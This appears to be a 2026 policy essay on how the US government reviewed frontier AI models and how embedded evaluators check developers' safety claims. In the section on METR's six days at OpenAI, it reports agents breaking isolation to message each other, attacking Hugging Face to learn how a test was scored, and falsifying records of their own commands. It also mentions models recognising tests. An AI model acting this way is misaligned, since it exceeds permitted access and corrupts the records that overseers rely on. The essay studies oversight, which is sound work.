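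Anthropic received the letter on June 12, and it raised new doubts when Bloomberg made it public on June 16. The letter relied on a regulation about military intelligence users in specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but it restricted people of every foreign nationality. It did not explain what military intelligence use the models would serve, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, and it did not mention cybersecurity, according to Gizmodo. The letter also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, which seems a closer fit.

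The harder question is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export at all. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. A model's weights probably are technology in this sense, but Fable's users send prompts and get answers without ever receiving the weights. The Harvard essay calls it a considerable stretch to treat that as a release, because Commerce had said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not reveal it, and had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

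Commerce could reply that access may eventually give away part of the technology, because foreign laboratories can copy some of a model's abilities by sending it huge numbers of questions and training on the answers. It could also reply that individual answers might count as technology if they contain information needed to build controlled cyberweapons. Neither reply fits the directive very well. The essay notes that export law doesn't normally treat compiled software as a release of source code, even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The second reply could justify blocking dangerous answers, but justifying a ban on every foreign user would also require evidence that Anthropic's filters did not work.

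Rozenshtein called the government's legal framework at least plausible on June 15, before the letter was public. The same article mentions that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, evidently because members thought existing law did not clearly cover it. Now that the letter is public, the Harvard essay's more sceptical view looks stronger.

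Courts may never decide this legal question. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which may have left the judge with little to rule on. Anthropic complied and negotiated. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, so 18 days of talks were probably much cheaper than a year of litigation, even with a good chance of winning. The government can therefore get companies to comply using a legal theory that a court might reject.

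### OpenAI holds back GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before Anthropic shut down its models, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Officials previewed what the model could do and asked the company not to release it widely at first. On June 24, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick and explained the plan to staff. The Information reported that Altman presented a limited release as the best route to a wide one, but told employees in a memo that OpenAI did not want to work this way in the long term.

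The limited preview began on June 26 with about 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Accounts differ on who chose them. OpenAI said in its announcement, reproduced in MLex's *OpenAI announces 'limited preview' of GPT-5.6 at White House's request* (2026), that it had told the government which partners were taking part. According to most press reports, the government had approved the partners. The difference matters because a company that waits for officials' approval, rather than merely informing them, has given up control over its customers.

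CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had approved the wider launch. OpenAI announced the launch late that night, and the model became generally available on July 9. The restricted stage lasted 13 days. Nobody has said publicly whether the tests led OpenAI to change the model.

A White House official denied that companies need government permission to release models. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in a statement to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026), adding that the timing and scope of releases are entirely up to companies. The official cited the clause in the June order that rules out mandatory licensing.

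As a statement about the law, this was probably correct. No order like the one against Anthropic applied to GPT-5.6, and OpenAI itself called its arrangement voluntary, as Fortune (2026) reported. But the company had postponed a product launch at the government's request, and said publicly that it didn't want this sort of process to become the "long-term default", according to DW. (Whether OpenAI got gentler treatment than Anthropic is a separate question about favouritism.)

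### A finished framework that the public cannot read

Both disputes took place before the framework existed. The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The day after the announcement, officials went through the text with staff from more than ten companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Some participants apparently still thought it needed work, and they discussed holding another event. Forlini (2026) could not establish whether the text was final in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

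Little is known about the framework's terms. It should set out the conditions of government access, such as confidentiality and the protection of a company's intellectual property, because the June order called for them. It would cover the most advanced closed models from American developers and exempt open-weight ones, according to three people familiar with the policy cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). 高 (2026) reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* that government advisers told companies at the meeting that they would not test open-weight models for the time being, so the exemption may be temporary.

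No single department was in charge of the reviews at that point. The National Cyber Director, the Treasury Secretary and the Commerce Secretary were leading them jointly, so even the companies taking part in the negotiations may not have known whom to call.

The government's explanation for withholding the framework's text was thin. The June order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. A White House official conceded this to Axios, but said that being unclassified did not oblige the government to "broadcast" things to everyone. That reply gives no reason to keep the framework private. Secrecy about how the government stores an unreleased model would be easy to defend, but it is much harder to see what an adversary would gain from learning how many days a review takes or whether a company can challenge the result.

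Criticism came from across the political spectrum. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask how it evaluated models and on what basis it had restricted Anthropic's. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to regulating such an important technology through secret and voluntary rules. Londoño (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, also attacked the secrecy in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and right asked in September for the framework to be published.

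The framework's text was still private on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The administration has since declined to give key documents to the nonprofit that sued for them, and the text appears to have still been unpublished in early December. The government doesn't appear to have announced a review under the framework, and the participants may have agreed not to discuss one. After four months, outsiders can't tell whether officials use the framework consistently, only when they choose to, or not at all.

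### Is it licensing?

A licensing system requires companies to get permission before they act and punishes those that act without it. It normally also has published criteria and a deadline for decisions. The two cases from June and July fit parts of this description.

| Feature of a licence | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission before release | Not required, and Anthropic released the model without it | Not required by law, but OpenAI waited until talks had ended |
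| Power to refuse | Yes, over access by foreign nationals | None that the government invoked |
| Penalty for going ahead | Yes, under export law | None in the June order |
| Published criteria | None | None |
| Deadline for a decision | None | None announced |

For 18 days, Fable 5 was literally subject to a licensing requirement. Commerce had told Anthropic that it needed a licence to serve foreign users, and because the company couldn't separate them from Americans, the requirement covered the whole market. The White House is right that the June order created no licensing system, but that has little bearing on this case because Commerce had relied on a different law.

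The GPT-5.6 case is harder to judge. In the government's favour, OpenAI had begun cooperating before the directive against Anthropic, so fear of the same treatment can't fully explain its cooperation. A careful company might also want expert testers to examine a powerful model even if it had nothing to fear from the government. CAISI had been testing OpenAI's models by agreement since 2024.

But OpenAI accepted the limited release less than two weeks after the government had shut down its main competitor's best model, and said at the time that it would have preferred a different approach. It could not safely assume that refusing would have no consequences. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that companies have no real room to refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security. Her claim seems right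 for developers whose models are good enough at hacking to attract the government's attention. It is less convincing for other developers, since the reported terms exclude open-weight models and most models would presumably fall below the threshold.

The term "licensing" captures the pressure on developers but misdescribes the procedure. Anthropic released Fable 5 without waiting for approval, and the government intervened only after it had learned of a flaw. Governments commonly have the power to withdraw dangerous products in other industries. Car makers, for example, can sell a new car without a permit, but regulators can order a recall if it proves unsafe. In the American AI cases, however, no statute defines when the government may withdraw a model, what evidence it needs or how a company can get the decision reversed.

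In some ways companies would be better off with a real licence. A developer applying for one could read the criteria, ask for reasons and plan around a deadline. Anthropic had none of this in June, and said it supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process. The informal system is fast. It resolved each case in less than three weeks, whereas Congress has still not passed a law on the subject. But it was fast partly because it left out the steps that would have shown whether the government was right about Fable 5.

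The government could show that its system is voluntary if a leading developer declined a request, released a powerful closed model anyway and suffered no retaliation. No developer is publicly known to have tried this.

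## Which approach lets outsiders check what a developer does?

Bespoke deals let a few outsiders check much more than any statute lets the public see, but the company decides what they may examine and can withhold much of the evidence. Statutes let anyone check that a document exists, and they let officials punish a company if the document is false. Under either approach, outsiders have so far learned little about whether companies act on bad test results.

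### Four parts of one claim

Suppose a company says that it tested a new model for dangerous cyber capability before releasing it. OpenAI has made a claim of this kind about GPT-5, for which it says it arranged outside assessments that included offensive cybersecurity. An outsider could try to verify four things:

1. A document describing the test exists.
2. Someone ran the test.
3. The company reported the result accurately.
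4. The company acted on the result.

Anyone can look for a document on a company's website, but confirming that a test took place requires records or a witness. Judging whether the company reported the result accurately is harder still, because the outsider also needs to know how hard the testers tried. A weak attempt to get a model to hack something will produce a reassuring score. The hardest thing to check is whether the company acted on the result. For that, the outsider needs to see how the company made its decisions and, ideally, some evidence of what it would have done without the test.

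The scores for the 2023 White House pledges are based on what companies published, so they mostly show that documents exist. CAISI's staff run their own tests, which gives them good evidence about a model but less about the company's conduct. Embedded assessors, who have ongoing, employee-like access to a company, could in principle check all four things.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough. Some of the worst risks arise while a company uses the model internally, often long before release. Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. And a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is an evaluator that wants this kind of work. But the Hugging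 Face break-in supports it. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so no test of a finished product would have caught them.

### Who got inside, and on what terms

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared the idea to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Sam Altman pledged on September 12 that OpenAI would do the same. Six days later, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations proposed terms for this access in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted every frontier developer to host several evaluators, who would keep full editorial control, do no other significant business with the company, and take no payment that depended on their findings. They also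 wanted evaluators to be open about their access and the terms they had accepted.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees got company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which get less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic was in early talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked in July.

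OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces many of the terms. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to test four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

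METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers but will also publish some of what it learns. The research lab Transluce is the fourth assessor.

Anthropic made the broader promise. It gives METR access like an employee's, while OpenAI gives each assessor "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers, depending on what the assessment needs. METR can set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within the one training run. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's voluntary agreements but argues that they fall short of what Altman pledged in September. That seems right on the published terms, although OpenAI calls this a first phase and may widen access later.

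OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and on safeguards during training and internal use. They may not cover the cyber claim, which is about how well a model can hack. OpenAI could then have four respected teams on site, none with a mandate to check whether it had tested the model's hacking ability properly.

The two companies' rights over publication are fairly similar. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can have sensitive material removed. For METR's first long report from inside the company, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, while METR kept the right to tell readers that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

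At OpenAI, Apollo can likewise explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and the company may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also agreed to publish what it hears from staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal. This rule protects the company from having careless remarks published, but staff are often the only witnesses to how a company reached a decision, so it will probably limit Apollo's reporting most when Apollo asks whether OpenAI acted on a warning.

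OpenAI can also request delays to publication, according to its announcement of the agreements. This matters more the longer the delays are. METR's report on its stay at Anthropic appeared on November 5, a week after the stay ended, so redaction didn't delay it much.

METR takes no payment from the companies for these assessments, which is stricter than the open letter requires. It does accept free use of their models, and used roughly $400,000 worth over six days at OpenAI in July and August. Those credits paid for analysis rather than salaries, so they are a weak reason to doubt METR's findings, but an evaluator that had to buy them would need a much bigger budget. Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its role closely resembles contract work, and relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly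 turned the offer down, which counts in favour of its independence.

The biggest weakness of these deals is how easily they can end. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, partly because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Amodei's comparison with banking fails here because bank supervisors have legal powers, and a bank that dislikes their findings can't remove them. Expelling METR would hurt Anthropic's reputation, perhaps badly after such a public promise, but letting an agreement lapse would hurt it less.

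Gyges also points out that METR has too few people and is socially close to the companies it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The objection is serious, and the best way to judge it is to look at what METR has published.

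### Anthropic's two versions of a number

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). To estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. The speedup matters because a company whose models improve themselves could advance faster than its safeguards.

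METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a decent reason and arguably a safety reason too. But METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outside experts can't suggest better interpretations of data they haven't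 seen.

The same access let METR compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it believed privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the company's August Risk Report. The public version acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic was less sure. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

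The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not false, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and the company's doubts about whether the threshold had been crossed. SB 53's good-faith exemption would make this hard to prosecute. An embedded assessor could spot the difference in emphasis and publish it, even though no law had been broken. This is the best evidence so far in favour of access deals as a way to check whether a company reports results fairly, and not just whether it lies.

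METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement weakens the suggestion that METR's social ties keep it from criticising the company, but it doesn't answer Gyges's point about revocable access.

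### METR's six days at OpenAI

The most detailed record of negotiated access comes from the summer of 2026, before either company had announced an embedded team. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let three outsiders work at its offices for a total of six days between July 29 and August 16. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra were METR staff, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

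The investigators could examine only seven agreed questions, listed in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The questions covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and why, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added a question about whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes.

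OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, which record what an agent did and the reasoning behind it. They asked for more and received about 200 others, along with a copy of the message board the agents had used to talk to each other. OpenAI had picked the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators suspected that the set was incomplete, so they drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to an agent in the transcripts. They could trace only three of the 15 messages about the attack.

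OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the team back and gave it nearly 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple, transparent search. This time the investigators could find the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages. They concluded that they had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

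This episode is both encouraging and worrying. Without the tracing exercise, METR might have based its account on less than a third of the evidence, which the company under investigation had chosen. There is no sign that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone. Earlier in August it had declined to assemble a broader dataset because of the time required, and the investigators had agreed to publish without it as long as they could describe the gap. OpenAI changed its mind after its own estimate confirmed the size of the gap. The prospect of a published report that drew attention to the missing data may have contributed to that decision, though METR doesn't claim that it did.

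In those six days, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored, whereas the company had concluded that they were trying to steal the answers. The agents had also learned to falsify parts of their own records. METR estimated that over 7% of the transcripts contained a fake record of a command, although the fakes it found were small experiments and easy to spot.

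Other things were beyond the investigators' reach:

- They could not question the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and closed it to its own researchers too.
- They could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to request each dataset.
- OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted. The investigators saw no evidence of redaction, but they had no independent copy to compare.
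- They did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope.
- The transcripts were so long that AI agents did most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the attackers, and METR could not rule out that they had misled it.

The last problem will probably get worse, even for officials with subpoena power, because no human team can read millions of words of machine reasoning in a week.

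OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the basic scope and terms of the work. It limited METR's public report to 30 direct extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so METR paraphrased some of the rest. METR reported no important redactions beyond those it described in the text.

In a footnote to its report, METR writes that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. Few organisations would admit this, and it is good evidence that access by invitation can soften a report even when the company has no veto. A regulator does not depend on being invited back, although it can also become too friendly with a company.

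According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident should also trace the misbehaviour to its causes in training and assess whether the developer's countermeasures would work, which could take weeks or months. The agreement with OpenAI covered neither. So the public got a good account of what the agents did, but almost no independent evidence about whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

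### The cyber claim under five arrangements

The table applies each arrangement to the company that says it tested a new model for dangerous cyber capability before release.

| Arrangement | Who can check | What they can establish | What follows if the statement is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | Anyone, using what the company publishes | That a document exists | No penalty under the pledge, but general law on misleading business practices may apply |
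| CAISI agreement | CAISI and the agencies that test with it | What the model can do in the government's own tests | No announced penalty, and perhaps no public report |
| Embedded assessor | A small team, if the claim is within its scope | Potentially all four things, from records, tests and staff | A public finding, subject to redaction, and the company can end the access |
| SB 53 | Anyone can read the company's summary, and the Attorney General can investigate | For readers, that a document exists. For the state, whatever an investigation uncovers | Up to $1 million per violation, with an exemption for reasonable statements in good faith |
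| EU AI Act | The AI Office | Potentially all four things, by demanding documents and testing the model | For a breach of the Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A pledge gives outsiders the weakest check because it is only a promise. If the company publishes a convincing account of a test that never happened, readers cannot tell. A leak or a lawsuit might reveal it later, and the company could then be liable for misleading people.

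CAISI can judge the model much better, since it can attack a version without safeguards. Its results might contradict the company's description of the model's abilities. They would not show whether the company had run its own test, because the announced terms cover access to models but not audits of a company's internal work. A company that knowingly lied to CAISI could face prosecution, since lying to federal officials can be a crime regardless of the agreement. But outsiders would learn of the problem only if the government chose to tell them.

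An embedded assessor could look up the test logs, ask the people who ran the test, and repeat part of it. It could also see whether a bad result had delayed the launch. Embedding an assessor is the only bespoke arrangement in the table that could show outsiders all four parts of the claim, although they would still have to trust the assessor about any evidence the company removed.

SB 53 requires no particular test, so a company that skipped the cyber test and admitted it might still comply. A company that falsely claimed to have run the test could face a penalty, but only if the claim concerned catastrophic risk, and most hacking falls well short of the law's threshold for that. The state's power to investigate may still deter false claims more than the fine does, because few companies would claim a test they hadn't run if an official could later demand the logs.

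The EU has the strongest formal arrangement. Developers must evaluate their most capable models, so skipping a test could itself be a violation, and the AI Office can fine a company that misleads it in response to a formal request. A false statement made only to the public is less clearly covered. The AI Office can also examine the model itself, and it is the only body in the table with a legal right to such deep access. But by early December its publicly known enforcement consisted of questions and warnings, and the unit that would do the testing was small.

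### Deep access for a few, shallow access for everyone

The case for making disclosure compulsory has grown stronger since the summer. The AI Office found the voluntary disclosures of OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient, and California alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only a minority of the cases in which it lost control of agents. METR's investigation could not have shown this, because its agreed scope did not cover whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern. The allegation came from the state's investigation, which didn't depend on OpenAI's view of what was relevant.

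One objection to compulsory disclosure is that it can turn into box-ticking. A company can satisfy a reporting rule with a table of passed tests that doesn't show how good the tests were. Cotra, one of the investigators who went into OpenAI, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies already publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. A law requiring every company to publish the same scores would make them easier to compare but no more informative.

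This reply is persuasive for risks that nobody knows how to measure, such as whether a model would try to escape human control. It is weaker for hacking, because a model either breaks into a test system or fails to. A rule could require a company to publish the targets it used, the number of attempts and the safeguards it switched off. Some box-ticking would remain, but readers would be more likely to notice a weak test. Some details would have to stay confidential, since a full account of a successful attack could help criminals.

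Cotra's argument also counts against relying on embedded assessors. Cotra thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about safety that anyone could cleanly prove or disprove. Without such claims, an assessor's conclusion is largely a judgement, and to question it, outsiders need the evidence, much of which Anthropic redacted.

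Apollo's four claims at OpenAI are an attempt to deal with this problem. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a developer state its safety claims and that evaluators then try to verify or falsify them. This should make it harder for a company to claim success after an uncritical evaluation. The document also warns that the assessments may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give the evaluators' findings little weight in decisions.

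Better terms could remove some of the weaknesses of access deals. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear procedures for escalating a serious concern. Apollo's visit will last four months and produce two reports, so its reporting will be close to the recommended pace, but the assessment won't be continuous. Companies could also agree to the same terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a single earlier exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

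Which approach serves the public better depends partly on which failure seems more likely. If companies mostly tell the truth but present their results too favourably, embedded assessors are the better check, since they can catch misleading emphasis that no court would punish. If a company is willing to hide a serious failure, it can also narrow an assessor's scope or let the agreement expire, and then only an official with legal powers can keep demanding answers. The 2026 record includes a documented example of favourable presentation, in Anthropic's two reports, and a so far unproven allegation of concealment, in California's suit against OpenAI.

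## Do negotiated arrangements favour some companies over others?

Negotiated arrangements let officials favour a company and make it hard for outsiders to tell whether they have. In the summer of 2026 the US government treated Anthropic more harshly than OpenAI, and most of the facts needed to judge whether it had a good reason are secret. Outsiders know more about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, because the company sued and the government had to defend its reasons in court. One court found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, and another upheld a related sanction. Uniform rules can also favour some companies, but outsiders can usually see how.

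### What would count as favouritism

Companies can be treated differently because their risks or conduct differ, so an outsider needs two comparable companies and officials' reasons for each decision to show favouritism. Reasons recorded at the time are the most useful, because officials can easily come up with an acceptable justification later. Equal treatment can also be favouritism if one of the companies deserved much stricter treatment.

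This test is hard to apply to conduct. Officials have good reason to be strict with a company that refuses to fix a dangerous flaw, but not with one that merely criticises the president. Much conduct falls between these, such as being slow to answer calls, and officials who dislike a company can easily describe it as uncooperative.

### Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026

OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, a less famous model built for security work, makes a closer comparison with Anthropic's restricted models than GPT-5.6, whose limited release is usually compared with the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5. OpenAI released an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber on June 22, while export controls still barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that the update scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of whether an AI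 agent can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had scored 83.8%. OpenAI also announced wider partnerships with organisations in countries such as France, Japan and South Korea, and the White House did not respond when Axios asked about the difference in treatment.

| | Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber update | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
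| Launch | June 9 | June 22 | June 26, to about 20 organisations |
| Cyber ability | 83.8% on CyberGym (Mythos 5) | 85.6% on CyberGym | Apparently slightly behind Mythos 5 |
| Reported flaw in safeguards | Yes, in Fable 5 | None made public | None made public |
| Government action | Licence required to serve any foreign national | None publicly known | Request for a limited release |
| Duration | 18 days | None | 13 days |
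| Reason given | The flaw and the company's response, but not in the letter itself | None | Security concerns, without published detail |

Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber had nearly the same score on CyberGym, and the government restricted only Mythos 5. CyberGym measures one skill, though, and the government said it was worried that someone had found a way past Anthropic's safeguards and that the company had responded badly. That would explain an order against Fable 5, but it is a weaker explanation for the order against Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to begin with and went only to selected partners. Axios also mentioned reports that personality clashes had contributed to the directive, which would be a bad reason if true.

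The treatment of GPT-5.6 counts against the idea that the administration was helping OpenAI. The administration asked the company to hold back its flagship model, which reached the general public eight days after Fable 5 returned. There were also decent reasons to be gentler with OpenAI. The company had previewed the model to officials before the dispute with Anthropic began. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the model had stayed below its threshold for critical cyber risk. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, the model found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. These are OpenAI's own results, and the government has not published any to compare them with.

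A proper comparison would need several facts that remain secret:

- any intelligence about who might have exploited the flaw in Fable 5
- CAISI's test results for both companies' models
- whether officials knew of similar flaws in OpenAI's safeguards
- what officials and Anthropic said to each other on June 12
- how officials decided which customers could have GPT-5.6 first

Even OpenAI's customers could not learn much about how the White House was approving them. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that the company sent names to the government and received feedback, and that its executives said they could not share how the approvals were made.

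On the public evidence, the two companies' conduct seems to justify part of the difference in how they were treated, but the rest is unexplained. That isn't enough to show favouritism. The government could resolve much of the doubt by explaining why it took no action on GPT-5.5-Cyber.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not treat those limits as a security risk at the time, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and it gave the company a top secret facility clearance while the limits were in force.

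In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Secretary Pete Hegseth held that no supplier should have a veto over military operations. In January 2026 he ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

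On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel its services as essential to national security. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on March 3. It was the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

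Martin (2026) reported in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* that on May 1 the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies to put their AI on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX. DefenseScoop (2026) counted eight, adding Oracle, and quoted the agreed purpose as "lawful operational use".

Leaving Anthropic out of these agreements was probably not favouritism. Hegseth's clause was, in effect, a uniform rule for suppliers, and Anthropic had rejected it. A customer may prefer suppliers that accept its terms. But that conclusion assumes the other companies accepted what Anthropic refused. OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked internal memo, Anthropic's Dario Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety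 theater". OpenAI's full contract does not appear to be public. If it gave OpenAI limits that the Pentagon had refused Anthropic, that would be strong evidence of favouritism.

The penalties are much harder to defend as a customer's choice. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms normally buys from someone else and does not forbid its other suppliers from doing business with that company.

### Two courts disagree

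Anthropic challenged the penalties in two courts because the Pentagon had imposed them under two laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in Northern California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. A 2010 law lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier when an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the definition. She also found that the government had retaliated against protected speech and denied the company a fair process.

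Lin relied heavily on what officials had written and done at the time. The whole justification was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who complained among other things that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect, and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic. Yet on March 4, a day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a possible contract, saying "I think we are very close here." Within weeks, the government was also discussing with Anthropic how agencies could use the company's new Mythos model.

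On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this designation rested on a broader 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its use. The majority held that good intentions were no defence. Anthropic said it had no remote switch to turn Claude off, but the court replied that the company shapes each new version in training and that the military cannot use old versions forever. The court found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation.

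The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The two courts still disagree about why the Pentagon acted, although Lin was also judging the wider bans of February 27. The appeals court's explanation fits the Pentagon's decision to stop buying, since Hegseth had tied his deadline to the contract term. Lin's explanation better fits the breadth of the punishment, because a refusal to accept one military contract term does little to explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude.

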